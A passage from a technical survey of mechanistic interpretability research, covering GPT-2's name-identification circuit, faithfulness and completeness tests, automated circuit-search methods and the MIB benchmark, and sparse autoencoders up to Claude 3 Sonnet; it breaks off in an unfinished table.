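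Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference of the circuit and $F(M)$ that of the whole model. The circuit is faithful if the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The gap was 0.46, compared with a whole-model average of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit may still leave out parts that the model uses. If a model had two separate circuits for a task, either of which was enough, a researcher could find one, see that it performed perfectly and miss the other. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when the same heads are removed from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

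$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. There are far too many subsets to try them all. The gap was small when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole types of heads. But when they built up subsets one head at a time, always choosing a head whose removal made a large difference, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original LD. The damaging subsets mixed heads of several types, and the researchers could not say what was missing from the circuit.

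Minimality requires every head to earn its place. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is necessary because a head with several near copies seems useless until the copies are gone. Every head passed, though the bar was low, at 1 per cent of the original LD. One backup head qualified by changing LD from 0.45 to 0.41.

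A comparison with a simpler circuit shows that faithfulness alone proves little. Wang and colleagues built a circuit from 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the backup and negative heads and a few weaker ones. Its gap to the full model was only 0.1, smaller than that of the 26-head circuit. However, removing random subsets or whole types of heads quickly showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete. The two circuits did about equally badly under the harder search for damaging subsets.

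### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once. LD fell by only 5 per cent, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads now wrote the right name to the output, and one of the negative name movers now contributed to the right answer. The researchers expanded the circuit to include the eight strongest new contributors. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers even in the intact model, while the others behave in more varied ways, such as copying both names equally.

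This is a serious problem for ablation, because a researcher who removes a part and sees little change would normally conclude that the part does little. Here the three most important heads at the output looked almost dispensable. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the compensation by comparing a head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit with the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts have made up the other 0.3. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers when another language model recalled facts. They warned that ranking parts by the total effect of ablating them would misrepresent how the intact network works.

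Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so rewards it for coping with damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation, in which nothing switches on at all. They vary the signal from an important part gradually, using a dose $\lambda$ that is 1 for its normal activation, −1 for its activation on a prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between. The contribution of a later part $r$ then follows a straight line,

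$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Suppose that $\text{own}_r$ is 0.2 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.5. In the intact model, the later part contributes 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so it works against the right answer. When an ablation reduces $\lambda$ to 0, the later part contributes 0.2. The increase comes only from removing the negative term, but to an observer it would look as if the later part were compensating for the ablation.

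Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach in the GPT-2 circuit followed such a line, all with negative slopes. Most of the evidence comes from a single true-or-false task in four larger models, where 68 of 81 later parts responded reliably to the dose. The account also explains why ablation methods disagree. Setting an activation to zero, to its average or to its value on a random prompt gives different doses, and the dose also varies between prompts.

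### TransformerLens and a common test object

Patching requires access to activations that software for running language models does not normally expose. TransformerLens, a library that Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, loads many openly available models into a common format and lets a researcher store any activation by name. It also provides hooks, points in the computation where the researcher can insert a function that reads or overwrites an activation. The researcher can then patch every head in turn with a short loop and reuse the code on another model with few changes. Zhang and Nanda used the library for their experiments on factual recall and Wang and colleagues' published code for the name task.

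GPT-2 small suited this style of work because its weights are public, it runs on modest hardware, and it has only 144 heads, so a researcher can test every head and even every pair. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the name task because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is earlier work to compare with. Each new study gave later ones more to compare with. Someone who invents a method for finding circuits can check whether it recovers the heads that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

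However, the circuit is so well known that an AI agent asked to discover it might simply remember it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes GPT-5's description of the circuit, which gets the main types of heads right but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. The circuit that researchers found by hand is also a doubtful standard for grading an agent's answer, because it did poorly on completeness.

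### Altered prompts and other metrics

Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. To test this, they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The model then gave "John" a higher logit than "Mary" in 23.4 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent without the added sentence. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

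The model's performance changed in the predicted direction, but it was better than the explanation implies. The simple algorithm would discard both names and have nothing left to output, yet the model still favoured "Mary" about three-quarters of the time. Either the heads behave differently on such prompts or something outside the described algorithm helps. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", but did not investigate further.

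The choice of corrupted prompt affects which heads a researcher finds. Zhang and Nanda patched each head on 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

| Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
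| First two names become random names | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First two names become random names | Probability | 9.9 | none |
| Random noise added to second "John" | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Changing the second "John" reveals heads that track which name is repeated, but only one of the three name movers. Changing the first two names reveals all three name movers but none of the S-inhibition heads. Both results are correct, because patching can only trace the information a corruption removes, and these two corruptions remove different information.

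Measuring probability can hide harmful heads. After the second "John" becomes "Mary", the model gives the original answer a probability of about 0.03, so a harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03, which is too little to stand out, whereas a logit can fall without limit. Noise is a worse problem because the model was not trained on noisy words. Under noise, the name movers split their attention almost evenly between the two names, and head 0.10, which Wang and colleagues had found to be helpful, appeared harmful. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words and measuring logit differences. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) add that researchers should repeat a patching experiment with several kinds of prompts and report how much the results vary.

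Circuits found by automated search have a similar weakness, because replacing a few example prompts with equivalent ones can change the result. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run the search on many random subsets of the prompts and keep only the connections it selects consistently. On GPT-2 tasks including this one, their circuits had up to 80 per cent fewer connections and were at least as accurate.

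### Formal tests of the circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned the informal criteria into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's performance still depends statistically on the full model's. The minimality test compares the effect of removing a connection from the circuit with the effect of removing one from a random path that the researchers added and assume to be useless.

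The name circuit failed all three tests, though two circuits that researchers had deliberately built into small transformers passed them. The equivalence test is very strict because it measures how often the circuit does worse than the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that did slightly worse on every prompt would fail. The minimality result is more informative, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the name circuit's connections with little effect.

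The circuit was also more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90 per cent of the model's connections, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. So Wang and colleagues had found a real circuit, although its boundary is partly arbitrary.

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) switched GPT-2 small to the other answer on more than 90 per cent of prompts by changing the outputs of only three heads. They took a prompt in which "John" is repeated and replaced the heads' outputs, at the last position only, with those from a run in which "Mary" is repeated. No single head or pair was enough. Wang and colleagues needed 26 heads because they disabled all the others. He, Wu and colleagues kept the whole model running, and the outputs they copied already reflected the earlier computation that finds the repeated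 name.

Such counts are less certain than they look. He and colleagues simulated cases in which a set of heads fell half a percentage point short of the required success rate. The set wrongly passed 38 per cent of the time when its success rate was estimated from 100 prompts, and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000 prompts.

### The same task in other models

Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium and found that some of the heads that most affected its output did not attend to the two names, so its circuit may be more complicated. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studied the task in six models, including the newer LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. It searched the activations at the second "John" and at the last position for small sets of directions whose removal would reduce the choice between the names to chance. In GPT-2 small, removing the set at the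 second "John" was enough. In the other five models, removing an equally small set at either position alone left performance well above chance, while removing both brought it close to chance. Ablating at one position would therefore have understated how much those models rely on these directions.

Even models with the same design and training data can differ in how many heads are needed to switch the answer. He and colleagues examined five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained the same way from different random starting points. All five needed two heads, where GPT-2 small needed three. They also compared ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small open model, all of which finished with 91 to 99 per cent accuracy on the task. Two runs needed one head, four needed two and three needed three, while the smallest set found in the tenth had five. In the run they followed most closely, accuracy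 stayed at or above 94 per cent from step 20,000 to the end of training, but the size of the smallest set they could find changed twelve times.

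## Automated circuit search and the MIB benchmark

Wang and colleagues found the name circuit by patching connections and deciding after each result where to look next. This takes too long to repeat for every behaviour of every model. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its heads and MLP layers, counting each head's query, key and value as separate inputs. Testing one connection takes at least one run of the model, and larger models have more connections and slower runs.

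Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided circuit research into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, with prompts and a metric to measure it. They then decide what counts as a part of the network. Finally, they patch repeatedly to remove everything the behaviour doesn't need. The paper and most later work automate only the last step, so a person still has to work out what the surviving parts do.

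### Pruning one connection at a time

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each part it takes the incoming connections one by one and replaces the signal with its value from a corrupted prompt. It then measures the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of output probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Let $G$ be the full model, $H$ what is left of it so far, and $H'$ the same network without the connection under test. ACDC deletes the connection for good if

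$$D_{KL}(G \| H') - D_{KL}(G \| H) < \tau,$$

where the researcher sets the threshold $\tau$. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On the name task, ACDC tended to miss the negative name movers, which are heads that work against the right answer. It never recovered them when the metric was the logit difference, which makes sense because removing such a head improves the score. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very low thresholds.

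The results also depended on the replacement activations. On two tiny transformers with known algorithms built in, ACDC did badly with activations from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

### Estimating every patch from gradients

Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, avoids the separate runs. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes when an activation changes slightly. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradients for all activations at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to connections and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). If a connection carries $e$ on the clean prompt and $e'$ on the corrupted one, the estimated effect of patching it on the metric $L$ is

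$$L(e') - L(e) \approx (e' - e)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}.$$

Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to score every connection, and the researcher keeps those with the largest scores.

The estimate assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate from $e$ to $e'$. Suppose the metric rises with $e$ but levels off at 1, so $L = \min(e, 1)$, and that $e$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers $L$ from 1 to 0, but the gradient at $e = 3$ is zero, so the estimated effect is −3 × 0 = 0. EAP would discard a connection that the behaviour depends on entirely. If the metric is KL divergence from the intact model's output, every connection gets an estimate of zero, because the divergence is at its minimum when the model is intact, and all gradients are zero there.

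In a small transformer that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relation between EAP's estimates and the true patching effects ($R^2$ = 0.27). EAP still did better than ACDC at recovering circuits found by hand on two of three tasks. Poor individual estimates can still produce a useful ranking if important connections mostly score higher than unimportant ones. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on what remains.

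Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with flat gradients by adding integrated gradients, an older technique for finding out which inputs affect a network's output. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions and averages the gradients. With $m$ steps, the score is

$$(e' - e)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left. \frac{\partial L}{\partial e} \right|_{\text{blend } k/m},$$

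where blend $k/m$ is that fraction of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. They use five steps. If $e$ in the example grows evenly with the blend, its five values are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first and 0 at the others, so the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. That is still short of the true −1, but the connection is no longer invisible. More steps would bring the score closer.

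On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, though circuits from real patching were sometimes more faithful than both. Earlier studies had judged search methods by how many parts of manually identified circuits they recovered. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG circuits both overlapped heavily with reference circuits even where their faithfulness differed. A circuit can contain nearly all the right heads and still fail because a connection between two of them is missing.

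### The circuit track of MIB

By 2025, researchers had developed many search methods but tested them on different tasks with different metrics. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It has two tracks, one for methods that find circuits and one for methods that find where a model represents a particular concept. Both use the name task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The concept track adds questions about cities. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, all from 2024 or earlier and far smaller than today's leading models.

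The benchmark fixes the corrupted prompt that goes with each clean one. For a circuit $C$ in a network $N$, with $m$ the logit difference and $\varnothing$ the network with everything ablated, faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A faithfulness score of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer exactly as strongly as the whole network does. The score can be far above 1, because a circuit may leave out parts of the network that work against the right answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another.

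Researchers had used "faithfulness" both for how well a circuit performs and for how closely it matches the model. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores. Let $C_k$ be the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a fraction $k$ of the connections. Then

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that perform better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises any departure from the model's performance, including improvement, and 0 is best. The benchmark estimates both from ten circuit sizes between 0.1 and 100 per cent of the network. Averaging over sizes avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but half of the range consists of circuits that keep more than half of the network. Circuits with 1 to 2 per cent of the connections, the size Hanna and colleagues were looking for, barely affect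 either score.

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary model, so InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, uses models trained to contain a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained such a model for the name task and scored how well each method ranked the true circuit's connections above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores about 0.5.

| Method | CMD: names, GPT-2 | CMD: names, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
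|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Real patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole parts | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average over both scores. Surprisingly, real patching, which EAP and EAP-IG approximate, did much worse than either of them on Qwen-2.5. On the known circuit, it did worse than random scores. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, as it is so slow. They also point out that the effect of ablating one connection imperfectly predicts the effect of ablating many together. Methods that select whole parts did poorly because including a part also includes all of its outgoing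 connections.

### Concepts, plain neurons and SAE features

The concept track starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a model uses, such as that it adds by carrying the one. In 17 + 25, the last digits sum to 12, so the carry is 1. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. A researcher proposes which part of an activation vector stores the carry, then runs the model on 17 + 25 with that part replaced by its value from 30 + 47. If the proposal is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer.

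Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of dividing up the vector. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses examples of the concept to train directions that make the swaps work. For neurons (here, the individual numbers in the vector) and features from public sparse autoencoders (SAEs), they trained only a mask that selects which ones to swap. SAEs are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features. The table gives three of the results, averaged over layers.

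| What is swapped | City's continent, Llama-3.1 | Position of the right answer, Gemma-2 | Carrying the one, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 75 | 77 | 54 |
| Selected plain neurons | 68 | 63 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 64 | 51 | 38 |
| The whole vector | 53 | 44 | 35 |

Plain neurons had the higher average in all 16 comparisons with SAE features, sometimes by only a point. This is evidence against using SAEs to isolate a known concept. It is weaker evidence about using them to discover unknown concepts, where DAS doesn't help because it requires the researcher to specify the concept in advance.

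Every method performed at chance when locating the carry-the-one variable in Gemma-2, and little better in Llama-3.1. The models may not carry the one at all, or they may represent the carry nonlinearly, and the benchmark results are consistent with both. The methods did better on the name task. The best division of Wang and colleagues' four S-inhibition heads assigned the position of the repeated name to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and the name itself to head 8.10. DAS separated the two signals further by using directions within the heads.

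### A public leaderboard and a shared task

Mueller and colleagues put a leaderboard for each track on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Anyone can develop a method on the public examples and upload either circuits or a score for every connection. The leaderboard then evaluates the upload on hidden examples. For the name task, the hidden examples contain names and objects that do not appear in the public test or training data.

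BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, turned the benchmark into a competition in 2025. The teams all looked for the same things and competed on method, rather than dividing up the models or behaviours as contributors to the Circuits thread had divided up neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports only three teams with eight methods in the circuit track and one team with two methods in the concept track.

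Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of three EAP variants and a slower method that learns which connections to prune. On the name task in GPT-2, this gave a CPR of 2.43, against 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Nikankin and colleagues, whose team included two of the organisers, recalculated the EAP-IG scores on many resamples of the prompts. They dropped connections that seemed helpful in one sample and harmful in another. Their CMD was among the best on most tasks they entered, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 it was 0.45, against 0.09 for plain EAP. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output, which worked well on the name task in GPT-2 (a CMD of 0.02) but badly in Qwen-2.5 (0.57).

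Arad and colleagues found no clear winner. Many entries were missing, and the averaging method had results for only three of the eleven combinations of model and task. No one compared how much computation the methods required.

In the concept track, Hirlimann and colleagues added nonlinear functions to DAS and raised its score for a city's continent in Llama-3.1 from 75 to 84. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can compute the concept itself and then appear to find it in a model that doesn't use it. The simpler of the two new methods did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't rule the problem out.

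### Unstable scores and unstable circuits

A benchmark fixes one way to measure faithfulness, which makes scores comparable without making that measurement the right one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices behind any such test:

- what counts as a part of the network
- whether to ablate parts, connections or entire paths
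- what to put in place of the ablated activations
- whether to ablate at every position in the text or only some
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

These choices affect what the circuit has to do. Wang and colleagues described the name circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, so two heads in the circuit could still pass information through a connection outside it. Ablating individual connections removes that possibility and makes the test harder. The test is easier when ablation uses averages, because the circuit does not have to supply the grammar. Miller and colleagues found that scores were highly sensitive to such details, and concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the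 researchers' method as well as the circuit.

In 2025 Méloux and colleagues treated circuit search as statistical estimation, with the prompts as the sample and the circuit as the estimate. According to Anani and colleagues, Méloux's team found that EAP-IG's circuits changed markedly when the prompts defining a behaviour were paraphrased.

### When several circuits fit

More prompts may reduce this variation, but they don't help if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. Suppose connections A and B each carry a signal of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric is their sum, capped at 1. Either connection is enough to keep the metric at 1. If ACDC tests A first, it deletes A because the metric doesn't change, and then has to keep B. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. EAP gives both a score of zero, because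 the metric is flat at a sum of 2. EAP-IG with five steps gives both −0.4, so its scores don't favour either connection.

The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful, but only {A, B} would pass Wang and colleagues' completeness test. That test is impractical to run in full on a real circuit. Conmy and colleagues found one task on which ACDC's result depended on the order of testing.

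In Khadka (2026), *MechRL*, three search methods produced circuits for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small with 163, 440 and 700 connections and faithfulness between 0.91 and 0.94. Circuits of very different sizes can therefore pass the same faithfulness threshold. The methods may not have found different mechanisms, though, because the smallest circuit might be contained in the others.

### Certified Circuits

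Certified Circuits, Anani and colleagues' method of searching on random subsets of the prompts, comes with a guarantee. Each of its 1,000 runs leaves out each example with probability $p$, and a connection enters the circuit if the search algorithm selects it in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs, with an allowance for sampling error. If the algorithm rejects it that often, the connection is certified as outside. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the connection out. With 99.9 per cent confidence, these certified decisions stay the same after up to

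$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

examples have been added, removed or replaced. With $p$ = 0.6 and $\tau$ = 0.95, the settings for image models, $r$ is 1. Deleting 99 per cent of the examples in each run would raise it to 59, but the search algorithm then needs a large collection to begin with. Paraphrasing every prompt could easily exceed either limit.

On the name task, the certified circuit needed 12.9 per cent of GPT-2's connections to choose the right name every time, while plain EAP-IG needed 30 per cent. Because the runs can share calculations, the procedure took only about 2.4 times as long as a single search.

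On a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94 per cent and the full network scored 7. These image results are less impressive than they look, because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that always named that class would score 100. A circuit that does so much better than the network is also a poor account of what the network does. Stability does not solve non-identifiability either. If A and B are interchangeable and ACDC always tests A first, it will keep B every time, and the circuit containing B will be certified.

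### A search policy that transfers

Khadka's MechRL trains a reinforcement learning agent to search for circuits. The agent starts with the 3,000 connections that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step, it removes a batch of them, cuts all the remaining outputs of one part of the model, or stops. Its reward rises as the circuit shrinks, with a heavy penalty if faithfulness falls below a target. Khadka trained one agent on twelve behaviours (four versions each of the name task, the year task and completing Python documentation), then froze it and tested it on seven others.

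For choosing the right pronoun, the frozen agent found a circuit of 628 connections with a faithfulness of 0.997. On a simple logical puzzle, it kept 1,175 connections and reached a faithfulness of only 0.826. Brief further training on the puzzle reduced the circuit to 290 connections and raised its faithfulness to 0.92. For the six behaviours with published circuits, the agent recovered most or all of the parts that earlier researchers had named. This is weak evidence that the agent had learned something, because several hundred connections can involve most of the model's heads. The finding that random circuits of the same size were not faithful is better evidence.

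The agent is not yet a practical replacement for ACDC, which found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours in Khadka's comparison. The agent needs about 2,500 runs of the model per behaviour, while ACDC needed between 3,400 and 19,900. But training the agent took about 600,000 runs, so it would have to search roughly 100 behaviours before it used fewer runs than ACDC overall. The further training takes another 40,000 runs per behaviour, which is more than ACDC needs for a full search. Khadka also had to leave out induction, the continuation of repeated sequences, because a faithful circuit required about 16,000 candidate connections.

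### A common file format

CircuitKIT, a software library from the company Lexsi Labs, addresses the problem that each circuit search method comes with its own code and file format. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) built it on TransformerLens and describe it in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each search produces a file in the same format, which records the model, the task, the algorithm and its settings, and a score for each part of the model. All the library's evaluation tools can read this file, and so can seven modules that use a circuit to change or examine a model, for example by pruning it or retraining only selected parts.

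The library includes thirteen search algorithms. Six have been tested on several families of models, and the other seven only on the name task in GPT-2. The library reports six kinds of check instead of a single faithfulness score because of Miller and colleagues' findings. These include whether the circuit survives a change of sample, whether it outperforms random circuits of equal size, and whether it carries over to a related task.

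CircuitKIT also helps users prepare prompts, a task whose difficulty has kept much circuit research on the same few tasks. EAP and EAP-IG subtract corrupted activations from clean ones position by position, so both prompts must have the same number of tokens. The library can build such pairs from a user's own table of questions and answers, and by default it discards pairs whose token counts differ. Before a search begins, it can check whether the model answers the questions correctly often enough for there to be a behaviour to explain.

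## Sparse autoencoders and the public libraries built around them

Every circuit search needs a list of parts to search. If the superposition hypothesis is right, neurons and attention heads are poor candidates because each may mix several features. From 2023, many researchers tried to avoid this problem by using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary.

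Barez and colleagues trace the method to sparse coding research in the 1990s. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field found that if every natural image has to be a sum of a few patterns from a large set, the best patterns resemble those that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to.

### How an SAE splits up an activation

An SAE has two layers. The encoder reads an activation vector $x$ and computes one number for each feature in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its number and adds up the results. As Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set it out, feature $i$ has the activation

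$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

and the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the encoder's weights and constant for the feature, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $c$ is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of them to minimise the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on feature activations that pushes most of them to zero on any given input. The researcher sets the balance between the two terms with $\lambda$. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, training could reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long, without making the features any sparser.

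The three features that shared two neurons in the earlier example had the directions $(1, 0)$ for A, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ for B and $(-0.5, -0.87)$ for C. Suppose an SAE has learned these directions, also uses them as its encoder weights, and has all constants set to zero. On the activation $(2, 0)$ the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero. The decoder returns 2 × $(1, 0)$, which equals the original activation. With $\lambda$ = 0.1 the loss is 0.2.

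The same activation can also be written as 3 of A plus 1 of B plus 1 of C. That reconstruction is perfect too, but its loss is 0.5, so training favours the description with one feature. The penalty also makes the SAE's activations slightly too small. If A's activation shrinks from 2 to 1.95, the error rises to 0.0025, but the penalty falls to 0.195, so the total loss drops to 0.1975.

Later designs avoid the shrinkage by controlling how many features are active rather than how strongly they activate. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest activations on each input. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and leave any activation above it at full strength. Many papers call a dictionary entry a "latent" rather than a feature, which leaves open whether it matches anything the network uses.

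### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tried the method on roughly the smallest language model that has the problem, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

One of its features responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron responds specifically to Arabic script, and the most similar one responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. An SAE for a second model, which was trained from a different random start, contained a feature whose activations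 had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first.

The team had chosen that feature because it was easy to check. To assess typical features, a team member scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. When the researchers replaced the MLP layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model kept 79 per cent of the benefit it gets from that layer. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5 per cent.

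Dictionary size is hard to choose because larger dictionaries split features into more specific ones. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer files as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, for letters, for digits, and for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. They suspected that a small dictionary summarises a larger set of true features, but nobody knows whether the splitting ever stops, or at what size it should.

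Cunningham and colleagues (2023) had independently reached the same method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Anthropic's paper had two dozen authors. Cunningham's project relied on computing power that the cloud company CoreWeave provided through the research group EleutherAI, model credits from OpenAI, small grants, and a mentoring programme called MATS. By the following year, Hoagy Cunningham was an author on Anthropic research.

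It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model until Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in March 2024. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model.

| Dictionary size | Features that never fired in 10 million tokens | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
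| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations at that layer, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.

The features were more abstract than those of the one-layer model. The most famous one responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

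That makes a good demonstration but a weak test, since the model never reaches such a state by itself. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a more convincing case, a feature for errors in computer code. It activated on a misspelt variable in Python, C and Scheme and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers raised the feature to three times its maximum on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the result that the code would have produced without the fault. These two effects would be unlikely if the feature merely accompanied errors.

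### Labels written by language models

Nobody can read the examples for 34 million features, so language models write most of the labels. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI developed the standard procedure in the 2023 project that Cammarata had started, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) summarises it. One model sees passages with a neuron's activations marked and writes a description. A model that sees only the description then predicts the activation on each word of new text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

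In this invented example, a feature responds to bridges, and two candidate labels compete.

| Word | Real activation | Predicted from "bridges" | Predicted from "cities" |
|---|---|---|---|
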